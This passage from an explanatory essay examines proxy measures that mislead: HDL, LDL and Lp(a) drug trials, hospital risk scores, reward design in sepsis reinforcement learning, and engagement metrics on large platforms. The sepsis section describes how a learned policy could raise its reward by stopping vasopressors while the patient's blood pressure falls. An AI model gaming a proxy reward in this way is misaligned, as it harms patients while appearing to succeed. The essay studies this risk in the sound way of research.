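| HDL | 38% lower | 7% lower (interval from 32% lower to 26% higher) |
| LDL | 54% higher | 113% higher (69% to 169% higher) |

The HDL correlation mostly disappeared, while the LDL correlation grew. The likely reason is that obesity, diabetes and smoking lower HDL and also damage arteries, so low HDL is a good sign of arterial damage but not much of a cause of it. In the click example's terms, the drugs raised HDL by a new route.

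Voight's study came out ten days after Roche had halted the dalcetrapib trial for lack of effect. This was too late to help the first two companies, but Eli Lilly had not yet begun its outcome trial of another CETP inhibitor, evacetrapib. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues (2017), in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, report that the drug more than doubled HDL in a trial of 12,092 patients but had no effect on cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.01, interval 0.91 to 1.11).

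### Why anacetrapib's benefit counts for LDL

One drug in the class, Merck's anacetrapib, did reduce major coronary events. *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease* (REVEAL Collaborative Group, 2017) reports the REVEAL trial of 30,449 patients on statins. Over about four years, 10.8% of patients on anacetrapib had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo, a relative reduction of 9% (confidence interval 3% to 15%).

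Anacetrapib raised HDL by 43 mg/dL. At the observational rate of 22% per 15 mg/dL, that should have cut events by

1 − 0.78^(43/15) ≈ 51%.

It also lowered the cholesterol in all the other particles, chiefly LDL, by 17 mg/dL. The rule for LDL-lowering drugs gives

1 − 0.78^(17/38) ≈ 11%,

which is very near the 9% observed. LDL explains the whole benefit, with nothing left over for HDL to explain. Since dalcetrapib raised HDL without lowering LDL and did nothing, most cardiologists credit the LDL.

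Evacetrapib lowered measured LDL cholesterol by nearly 30 mg/dL compared with placebo, which should have prevented about 16% of events, but it did not reduce events. One reason may be that follow-up lasted only about two years. Another may be that LDL cholesterol is itself a proxy for the number of harmful particles. Ference, Kastelein and colleagues (2017) studied people who had inherited both CETP variants and variants that mimic a statin. Their LDL cholesterol was lower, but their particle count had fallen by less than the cholesterol reading would suggest, and their risk followed the particle count. Adding a CETP inhibitor to a statin may similarly remove cholesterol from the particles while leaving many of the particles in place.

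Developers now promote CETP inhibitors for lowering LDL, which was a side benefit in 2006. Buzby (2025), in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, reports a conference talk proposing them for high-risk patients who miss their LDL goals. PREVAIL, an outcome trial of the newest one, obicetrapib, is under way with more than 9,000 patients, but no result appears to have come out by early December 2026. Another trial, MEDICI, is comparing obicetrapib with a rival drug on the percentage change in LDL after 84 days, according to Campbell. If LDL is what matters, PREVAIL should show a benefit about as large as the fall in LDL particles implies, regardless of how much HDL rises.

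### LDL, where genetics and trials agree

Statin trials had shown in the 1990s that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks, so genetic support for LDL was partly hindsight. But genetics did predict in advance the effect of drugs that block PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL from the blood. *Sequence Variations in PCSK9, Low LDL, and Protection against Coronary Heart Disease* (Cohen, Boerwinkle and colleagues, 2006) followed Americans for 15 years and compared those with weakened PCSK9 genes to the rest. Black participants with the strongest mutations had 28% less LDL and 88% less coronary disease, though there were fewer than a hundred of them. White participants with a milder variant had 15% less LDL and 47% less coronary disease.

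Eleven years later, a trial of 27,564 patients confirmed the direction of the predicted effect. Evolocumab, an antibody that blocks PCSK9, lowered LDL by 59% and cardiovascular events by 15% (hazard ratio 0.85, interval 0.79 to 0.92). A later trial tested evolocumab in high-risk patients who had not had a heart attack or stroke. Over a median of 4.6 years, 6.2% of patients on evolocumab had a coronary death, heart attack or ischaemic stroke, compared with 8.0% on placebo (hazard ratio 0.75, interval 0.65 to 0.86), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025).

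The latest result concerns inclisiran, which stops the liver from making PCSK9 and needs only two injections a year after the first few months. ORION-4 randomised 16,124 patients with arterial disease in the United States and Britain. On 23 November 2026, HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026) reported that the drug had significantly reduced the combined rate of coronary death, heart attack, ischaemic stroke and urgent surgery or stenting. *Twice Yearly Inclisiran Cuts MACE Risk in First siRNA Outcomes Trial* (Steinzor, 2026) notes that Novartis, the drug's maker, is withholding the hazard ratio and the absolute reduction until publication in 2027. ORION-4 therefore supports the direction of the forecast for now, but nobody outside the trial can yet check the size of the effect.

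In July 2026, American regulators approved enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form, on the basis of LDL alone. It lowered LDL by more than half, but there was no data yet on heart attacks. Ray defended using it in his interview with Campbell, arguing that lowering LDL by five different pathways has already shown benefits. That is the best argument for any of these proxies. If several drugs with different side effects all lower a marker and all prevent the disease, it is hard to explain the benefit by anything other than the lower marker.

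The PCSK9 studies also show how much the length of exposure matters. The milder variant lowered LDL by about 20 mg/dL and coronary disease by 47%. By the rule from drug trials, a 20 mg/dL reduction should prevent only about 12% of events. A lifetime of lower LDL seems to do several times as much good as a few years of it, so a drug will do less than the genetic estimate suggests.

### Lp(a), where the forecast failed

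Lp(a) looked like an even better candidate than LDL had been. Levels differ enormously between people, hardly change with diet, and depend mainly on the LPA gene, so inheritance provides a strong natural experiment. Kamstrup and colleagues (2009) used the length of a repeated stretch of that gene in more than 40,000 Danes to estimate that doubling Lp(a) raises the risk of a heart attack by 22%. In *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease*, Burgess, Ference and colleagues (2018) estimated that a drug would need to lower Lp(a) by about 100 mg/dL (interval 71 to 137) to reduce coronary disease in a trial by about 22%, the same reduction expected from lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL.

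Novartis's pelacarsen blocks the liver's production of the extra protein in Lp(a). The Lp(a)HORIZON trial gave monthly injections of pelacarsen or a placebo to 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and an Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dL. Novartis announced in September 2026 that the trial had missed its main goal. The full figures followed on 7 November at a meeting of the American Heart Association. Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the association's press release, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

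Cho, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) report in *Pelacarsen and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with High Lipoprotein(a)* that over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of patients on pelacarsen had a cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke or urgent procedure to reopen a heart artery, compared with 12.1% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.15. In NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026), Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the study, said he was shocked.

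How badly did the forecast miss? After a year, the median Lp(a) was 64 nmol/L on pelacarsen and 233 on placebo, according to Gesund.at's *Pelacarsen senkt Lp(a), verhindert aber keine Herz-Kreislauf-Ereignisse* (2026). The difference corresponds to something like 75 mg/dL, though the two units have no exact conversion. Using the estimate from Burgess and colleagues,

1 − 0.78^(75/100) ≈ 17% fewer events.

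The trial's interval includes reductions of at most 10%. About a fifth of the patients on pelacarsen stopped taking it early, and removing a fifth of the effect on Lp(a) lowers the forecast to about 14%. It falls to 10% only if we also use the most pessimistic end of Burgess's interval. The forecast could therefore still be right, but this is unlikely because it requires several unfavorable assumptions to hold at once.

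The trials of all three markers can now stand side by side.

| Drug | Main change in markers | Genetic forecast before the result | Hazard ratio for events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | HDL up, LDL down | No large study yet | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | HDL up | Little or no benefit, from limited data | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | HDL up, LDL down | Nothing from HDL, some benefit from LDL | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | HDL up, LDL down | Nothing from HDL, some benefit from LDL | 0.91 |
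| Evolocumab | LDL down | Clear benefit | 0.85 and 0.75 |
| Inclisiran | LDL down | Clear benefit | Reduced, figure unpublished |
| Pelacarsen | Lp(a) down | Clear benefit | 1.02 |

This list is short and its rows are not independent, since four of the drugs act on CETP and two on PCSK9, but the pattern makes sense. If people who have had more of a marker all their lives are no healthier for it, a few years of a drug that raises it are unlikely to help, and the forecast of no benefit from raising HDL held up. A positive genetic result is weaker evidence that a drug will work, because a few years of treatment late in life may not undo the effects of lifelong exposure. Almudena Castro Conde, president-elect of the Spanish Society of Cardiology, makes the same point in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), saying that genetics is better at ruling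 out directions than at showing which one to take.

Genetic studies of a drug's target also cannot predict effects the drug has through other mechanisms. Torcetrapib, a CETP inhibitor, raised aldosterone, but variants in the CETP gene would not be expected to do so. Even a perfect genetic study of CETP would therefore have missed this harm.

### Rival explanations for Lp(a)HORIZON

The first possibility NPR lists is that Lp(a) does not cause heart attacks but is a marker for something else that does. For that to be true, the LPA variants would have to raise risk by some path other than Lp(a), yet in proportion to how much Lp(a) they produce. Ray finds that implausible and still regards Lp(a) as a cause, but he now doubts whether lowering it changes the rate of cardiovascular events in every kind of patient.

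Most of the other explanations concern the patients. Castro Conde points out that being born with high Lp(a) is very different from lowering it at 60, when plaque has already formed. Blaha (2026) reports in *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)* that the trial's patients were about 60 and that 81% had already had a heart attack. The 17% forecast reduced the expected benefit to account for late treatment, but that reduction was based on LDL and may need to be much larger for Lp(a). A separate explanation is that five years may be too short, in which case the same patients would benefit if they continued long enough.

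They were also unusually well treated. Their average LDL was 65 mg/dL, 95% took a statin, and more than half took a second LDL-lowering drug. Ray suggests that Lp(a) might do its damage by making plaque unstable, in which case lowering it may help only where new plaque is still forming. People with high Lp(a) have more heart attacks than others even when their LDL is low, which counts against this idea. But that comparison is observational, and the HDL case shows that such comparisons can mislead.

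The trial offers some evidence on whether the patients' Lp(a) was too low at the start, or fell too little, for a benefit to appear. Among patients who started at 90 mg/dL or more, about four-fifths of the total, the hazard ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.87 to 1.15), so there is no sign that the benefit grew with the starting level. Newer drugs lower Lp(a) by more than 90%. Starting from 236 nmol/L, that is a reduction of at least 212 nmol/L, only about a quarter more than the 172 nmol/L achieved with pelacarsen. Since a reduction of 172 had no visible effect, a reduction of 212 would work well only if there were some kind of threshold.

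Finally, pelacarsen may have done harm that cancelled its benefit, a milder case of what happened with torcetrapib. No evidence so far suggests this, and Castro Conde notes that serious side effects were slightly rarer on the drug than on placebo.

Trials now running should separate several of these. Olpasiran and lepodisiran, from Amgen and Eli Lilly, lower Lp(a) by a different chemical method. One olpasiran trial enrols patients with existing disease and leaves stroke out of its main outcome, which may help if Lp(a) matters mostly for the heart. Another trial takes people who have not yet had a first heart attack or stroke. The explanations imply different results:

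| If the reason is that... | Following pelacarsen patients for longer | A stronger drug in similar patients | Treating people before a first event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lp(a) is not a cause | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| five years is too short | Benefit appears late | Benefit only if the trial runs longer | Benefit grows with time |
| the arteries were already damaged | No benefit | No benefit | Benefit |
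| other risks were already under control | No benefit | No benefit | Benefit, mainly in people with higher LDL |
| the reduction was too small | No benefit | Benefit | Benefit with a stronger drug |
| pelacarsen itself does harm | No benefit | Benefit | Benefit with a different drug |

The last two rows give the same results. Telling them apart would take a trial of a newer drug at a dose low enough to reduce Lp(a) only as much as pelacarsen did.

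The rows about damaged arteries and controlled risks describe a failure of transportability. The causal effect could be real in the general population that the geneticists studied but too small to detect in older, heavily treated patients. Geneticists often had records of age, statin use and earlier heart attacks, but they could not have corrected for this by reweighting their data. Everyone in those data with low Lp(a) had had it since birth, so the data included nobody who had spent 60 years with a high level and then lost most of it.

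## Hospital risk scores that depend on how patients are treated

Hospitals often use predicted risk as a proxy for need when deciding who gets a bed, a nurse's time or a scarce therapy. But the model that predicts risk learns from past patients whom doctors had treated. A low score can therefore mean that a patient is in little danger, or that similar patients are in great danger but have usually received excellent care.

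### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. One of the readable rules that a program learned from such data was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

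The pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. They probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project. The causal diagram has two paths from asthma to death:

asthma → death (raises the risk)

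asthma → intensive care → death (lowers the risk)

A model that sees only asthma and death learns the combined effect of both paths:

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) × P(care | asthma),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care. Suppose that 6% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. If all of them go to intensive care, the model correctly learns a risk of 6%. Now the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. The asthmatic patients go home, and 25% of them die. The score was accurate because of intensive care, and using the score for triage takes that care away. This is an altered mechanism, since the patients are the same but the rule that assigns their care has changed.

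Reweighting could not have corrected the score. The model's 46 inputs included asthma but not treatment, and if nearly every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the records contained hardly any who had stayed at home.

The researchers noticed the problem in time and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, over neural networks, their most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma but could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that was more accurate than logistic regression and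 that people could still read. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and they suspect the same cause.

The simple repairs are all incomplete. Setting the weight on asthma to zero makes asthmatic patients look average, which still understates their risk at home. If the asthma column is deleted and the model retrained, the weight on wheezing, another of the 46 inputs, might reflect part of the same pattern. A complete repair requires the death rate of asthmatic patients without intensive care, which can't be determined from the data.

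Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under usual care.

### Harmful predictions that stay accurate

After a hospital introduces a risk score, it may check whether the score still separates patients who do well from those who do badly. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can pass this check while harming patients.

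They consider a model that splits patients into two groups, and a treatment that either everybody or nobody received before the model was deployed. After deployment, the hospital treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. The model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if one group's outcomes get worse. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital now reserves it for patients with a good prognosis, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if everybody was treated before, because patients with a poor prognosis lose a treatment that helped them.

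Their hypothetical example is radiotherapy for patients with late-stage cancer. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, but they also respond better to radiation. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital decides to keep radiotherapy for patients who are likely to live longest. With invented numbers:

| | Alive at six months if all are treated | Alive at six months if only slow-growing tumours are treated |
|---|---|---|
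| Slow-growing tumours (100 patients) | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours (100 patients) | 40 | 20 |
| All 200 patients | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two predicted values, AUC is the average of two shares: survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and deaths among patients with fast-growing ones.

Before: (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60

After: (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71

Twenty more patients die, yet the model appears to have improved, and its average squared error also falls from 0.24 to 0.22. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for dividing a loss of performance between input shift and pathway change. Methods of this kind would find no loss here.

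If the hospital had treated only the fast-growing tumours, 100 patients would have survived, as many as before, with half the radiotherapy. The model correctly predicted who would live longest, but the hospital needed to know who would benefit from treatment.

A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A useful model will therefore also lose its calibration.

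A model's AUC can fall even when the model is helping patients. Suppose nobody receives a certain heart drug, and 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. The hospital then starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, which halves that group's heart attacks to 15. Total heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon a policy that was working.

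The proof covers only a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown, but the conditions for it are common. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another hypothetical case, in which a hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant are below that threshold. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such predictions prevent learning even when they don't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment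 from a patient who would have died anyway, the death still seems to confirm the forecast.

In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such models focused mostly on predictive performance.

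### Predictions that change what they predict

The radiotherapy example is a case of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term to machine learning and gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In performative prediction, data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the deployed model's parameters θ, rather than from a fixed distribution D as in ordinary machine learning.

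This can change P(Y | X) without any input shift. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, assume that the patients before and after deployment are identical, including in how they would respond to treatment. In a simplified form that leaves out hidden variables, their result is

P(Y | X) = (1 − π(X)) × P(Y | X, untreated) + π(X) × P(Y | X, treated),

where π(X) is the share of patients of type X who receive treatment. The two probabilities on the right stay fixed, but the model changes π. For fast-growing tumours, π falls from 1 to 0, and survival falls from 40% to 20%.

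Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the radiotherapy example, a retrained model would predict 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. The hospital would make the same decisions as before, and the next year's data would match the model's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. *Performative Prediction*, a later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them.

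In the pneumonia example, retraining would make the model alternate between two wrong predictions. If it predicts that 6% of asthmatic patients will die, the hospital sends them home, where 25% die. The retrained model then predicts 25%, so the hospital sends asthmatic patients to intensive care again, where 6% die. No prediction could come true, since any prediction below 8% leads to a 25% death rate and any other leads to 6%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a proof from the 1950s that some public forecast will come true if the outcome responds continuously to forecasts. The proof doesn't apply here because the death rate jumps at the hospital's 8% threshold.

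Perdomo and colleagues likewise prove that retraining stabilizes only under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) drops that requirement and allows sudden jumps in the data, which is closer to how a hospital that uses a threshold behaves. But a stable model can still be harmful, as the radiotherapy example shows.

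Minimising prediction error after deployment does not solve the problem either. A model by Perdomo and colleagues has two groups of equal size. The forecasts are 0.5 + θ for one and 0.5 − θ for the other, and the actual rates are 0.5 ± (μ + εθ), where ε measures how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. The stable choice of θ, at which forecasts match the actual rates, is μ/(1 − ε), but μ/(1 − 2ε) gives the smallest squared error.

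In an example with μ = ε = 0.2, Y is a complication of surgery. If the forecasts had no influence, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would have complications. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The model with the smallest error predicts 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become 77% and 23%. Its forecasts are too extreme, but they push the groups' rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are closer to 0 or 100%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who cares only about accuracy would choose the second model, although it causes more complications in the high-risk group.

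### Health costs as a proxy for illness

A proxy can also be wrong for some patients even if nothing changes at deployment. American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for these programmes. By industry estimates, health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million Americans a year.

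The algorithm predicts what a patient will cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for a decision. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
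| Active chronic illnesses, average | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Actual cost per year, average | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits per year | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits per year | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile of the score | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Black patients cost more on average, but they were much sicker. Dividing average cost by the average number of illnesses gives roughly $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. At a given level of health, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients, according to KevinMD's *the unintended consequences of population health algorithms* (2020). Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care. Cost depends on both illness and how easily a patient can get treatment, so a patient who has trouble seeing a doctor gets a lower risk score for the same illness. Removing the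 disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Changing the racial mix of the training data would not have corrected this, because the relation between cost and illness differed between the two groups. The algorithm needed a different target. Healthcare Dive quotes the researchers' suggestion of predicting a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Anyone with access to the scores and medical records could also have easily detected the problem beforehand by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

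Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. This assumption can be wrong even if illness is measured perfectly. The radiotherapy hospital made the opposite assumption, which could also be wrong.

### Severity scores as rewards for sepsis treatment

Some researchers want an algorithm to recommend the treatment itself. They use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A common test case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for which doctors repeatedly adjust fluids and drugs. The goal is survival, but the algorithm can learn little about which decisions helped from a single reward at the end. Many researchers therefore reward it at every step for a lower SOFA score, which grades the failure of each of six organ systems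 from 0 to 4.

*Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trained such a policy on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The reward at each step was the negative of the patient's next SOFA score. In simulated treatment, the learned policy scored −5.33, compared with −5.59 for the doctors' policy and −8.27 for random treatment. Its gain over the doctors' policy was about a quarter of a point on a 24-point scale. Because the paper used the same score to train and judge the policy, the comparison cannot show whether more patients would survive.

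Treatment can also change the SOFA score directly. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the score's cardiovascular part depends on the patient's dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Under the usual definition, a patient on a high dose of noradrenaline gets 4 points, while an untreated patient with low blood pressure gets 1. Stopping the drug can therefore improve the score by 3 points while the patient's blood pressure falls, which would give a policy a new way to earn reward. Whether a policy learns to exploit this depends on how soon the low blood pressure damages other organs and raises their scores.

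Small differences in the reward formula matter too. *TECM* (2025), a study of the blood thinner heparin in surgical sepsis, rewards the drop in SOFA from one step to the next. Without discounting, these rewards add up to

Σ (SOFA now − SOFA next) = first SOFA − last SOFA.

The policy therefore receives the same reward for a patient who deteriorates badly and then recovers as for one who improves steadily to the same final score. The reward in the MIMIC-III study would penalise every step of the deterioration.

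The asthma problem also arises when an algorithm learns from old records, because doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, which can make the treatment look harmful. The algorithm can correct for this only if the records include what the doctors were responding to. The MIMIC-III study summarised each patient in eleven numbers, so it could easily have missed something a doctor noticed at the bedside. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the treatments themselves are partly hidden. Its method estimated a score of 62.1 for giving every patient intravenous treatment and 65.9 for giving it only to those with a SOFA score of at least 3, where lower is better, but it too used SOFA as the outcome.

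Researchers have begun to study the choice of reward directly. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trained policies with the same algorithm but different rewards: survival alone, SOFA combined with blood lactate, a general early-warning score, and a reward learned from doctors' notes. This isolates the reward's effect on the policy's decisions. But these studies from 2025 and 2026 all rely on past records or simulations built from them. To test whether a learned policy saves lives, hospitals would have to randomly assign some intensive-care units to use it and compare their death rates with those of the other units.

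## Clicks and watch time on large platforms

Online platforms can run randomised trials much more easily than hospitals can. Drawing on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs 10,000 or more trials a year. Most last two weeks or less. In a few, engineers kept the treatment and control groups separate for months or years, and in some of those the measured effect changed sign.

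When somebody opens a feed, a ranking program scores the available posts and puts the highest scores at the top. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the core of a typical score as a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Models trained on past behaviour supply the probabilities. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's program used ten kinds of prediction in April 2023, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Engineers who want to change the weights try the new version on a random group of users for a week or two and compare clicks, impressions (the number of posts users see) and similar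 measures. They therefore use short-run engagement both to train the program and, largely, to choose which version goes live. Most platforms also add terms for quality, such as a penalty for clickbait.

The company wants people to be still using the service months later, and users presumably want to feel that their time was well spent. Ranking by engagement serves both if people engage with what they value and come back because they valued it:

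value → engagement

value → return

Engagement and return share a cause here, like clicks and satisfaction on the news site in the opening example.

### Tests that changed sign

| Platform and change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fewer penalties for low-quality posts | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Less overall activity after two years |
| YouTube: lower ranking for tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
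| Facebook: only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Bing: deliberately worse search results | About 2% more queries per session on the first day | Fewer sessions per user, clearly so after about two weeks |

In the first Facebook test, the largest effects came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to carry advertising. The early rise in activity is consistent with a new route to clicks, like the news site's teaser headlines. Facebook's software already labelled clickbait and ad farms, so an analyst could have corrected for the extra clicks by reweighting on those labels, which is roughly what the penalties do.

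The later fall is harder to interpret. Users may have learned to distrust the feed, which would mean the mechanism had changed. Or they may have come back less often because the product was worse, which would also have happened at the start if anyone had waited long enough. The two groups' feeds may also have become more different, if Facebook kept adding new penalties for everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues, who take the figures from leaked documents and a 2023 book, don't say how large the fall was.

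YouTube had already changed its proxy once, in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. A misleading title can get people to click more easily than it can keep them watching for ten minutes, so including watch time made such titles less effective, but tabloid-style videos evidently still scored well by other means.

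After YouTube demoted those videos, watch time may have recovered because viewers came to trust the recommendations more, or because the ranking program, which keeps learning from new data, became better at choosing replacements. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) suggests analysing new users separately when habits might distort a result. That would help distinguish the two explanations, because a better ranking program would serve newcomers well from their first day, whereas regained trust could affect only people who had seen the old recommendations.

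### Telling a new route from a change in users

Some invented numbers show why the two are easy to confuse during a test. Suppose that clickbait raises clicks per visit by 1% at once, while visits slowly fall by up to 3% as people lose trust. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media the effect of a ranking change on daily users reaches half its final size in about a month. With time t in months, the change in visits is then

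−3% × (1 − 2^(−t)).

| | Clicks per visit | Visits | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two weeks | +1% | −0.8% | +0.2% |
| After one month | +1% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| After six months | +1% | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| Just after the clickbait stops | 0 | −3.0% | −3.0% |

The change would pass a two-week test, although its effect on total clicks turns negative a few days later. The last row is the most informative because both groups see the same feed again, so any remaining difference lies in the users.

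*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google's search advertising team measures learned behaviour. In the first, one group sees version A and the other sees version B for several months, and then both see the same version. The second lets the team measure learned behaviour while the test is still running. Each day, a fresh random sample of people who have almost always seen A sees B for that day only. The team compares them with people who have seen B for months. Both groups are seeing B that day, so only their histories differ.

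*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports that users who see poor ads become less likely to click on ads later, and attributes this to the relevance of the earlier ads and the quality of the pages they led to. Showing more ads could therefore raise revenue in a short test while teaching people to ignore ads. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which was good for both business and users, according to the paper. Amazon had a similar problem with pop-up ads. Blogger glinden (2012), who had worked there, recalls that the ads won their tests and stayed up for months before the company could show that they were reducing long-term revenue.

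The evidence from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is more detailed. A bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results, and queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked more useful next to bad results. Both numbers were measures of success for Bing's executives. Kohavi and colleagues trace the problem by splitting up the monthly number of queries:

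queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

In an experiment, the design fixes the number of users, so the total number of queries depends on sessions per user and queries per session. More sessions per user is a good sign because satisfied people come back, but more queries per session often means that users are struggling. Either change can raise the total, so the total alone can't distinguish between them.

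Recorded clicks can rise even when users don't click more. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code made pages slightly slower and clicks seemed to increase. Some browsers cancel the message that records a click if the user leaves the page too quickly, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Engineers could recognise this problem because the increase did not appear in Internet Explorer, which sent the message even if the user left quickly.

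*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 in which Microsoft deliberately gave half of 2.2 million Bing users an older, weaker ranking program. The share of queries that ended in a click and at least 30 seconds on the chosen page fell immediately. Sessions per user seemed to rise during the first three days, but this may well have been noise, as Kohavi and colleagues warn that early trends usually are. The later drop in sessions per user was real but small on average, because most users rarely saw a change in the top three results.

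The effect was much larger among about 5,000 users who saw a seriously worse result after the third week. For six or seven days they made more queries than similar users in the control group. Then they made fewer, and at the lowest point their daily sessions were about 20% lower. The share of their queries that were simple searches for a known website also rose from about 40% to as much as 64%, which suggests that people still used Bing to reach familiar sites but took harder questions elsewhere.

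This change in behaviour also made another proxy misleading. The share of queries that led to any click fell at first but later returned to about the control group's level, because the remaining queries were easier. An engineer watching only that number would have thought the problem had gone away. The drop in trust (a changed mechanism) had led to easier queries (an input shift), which hid the effect of the lower trust on clicks.

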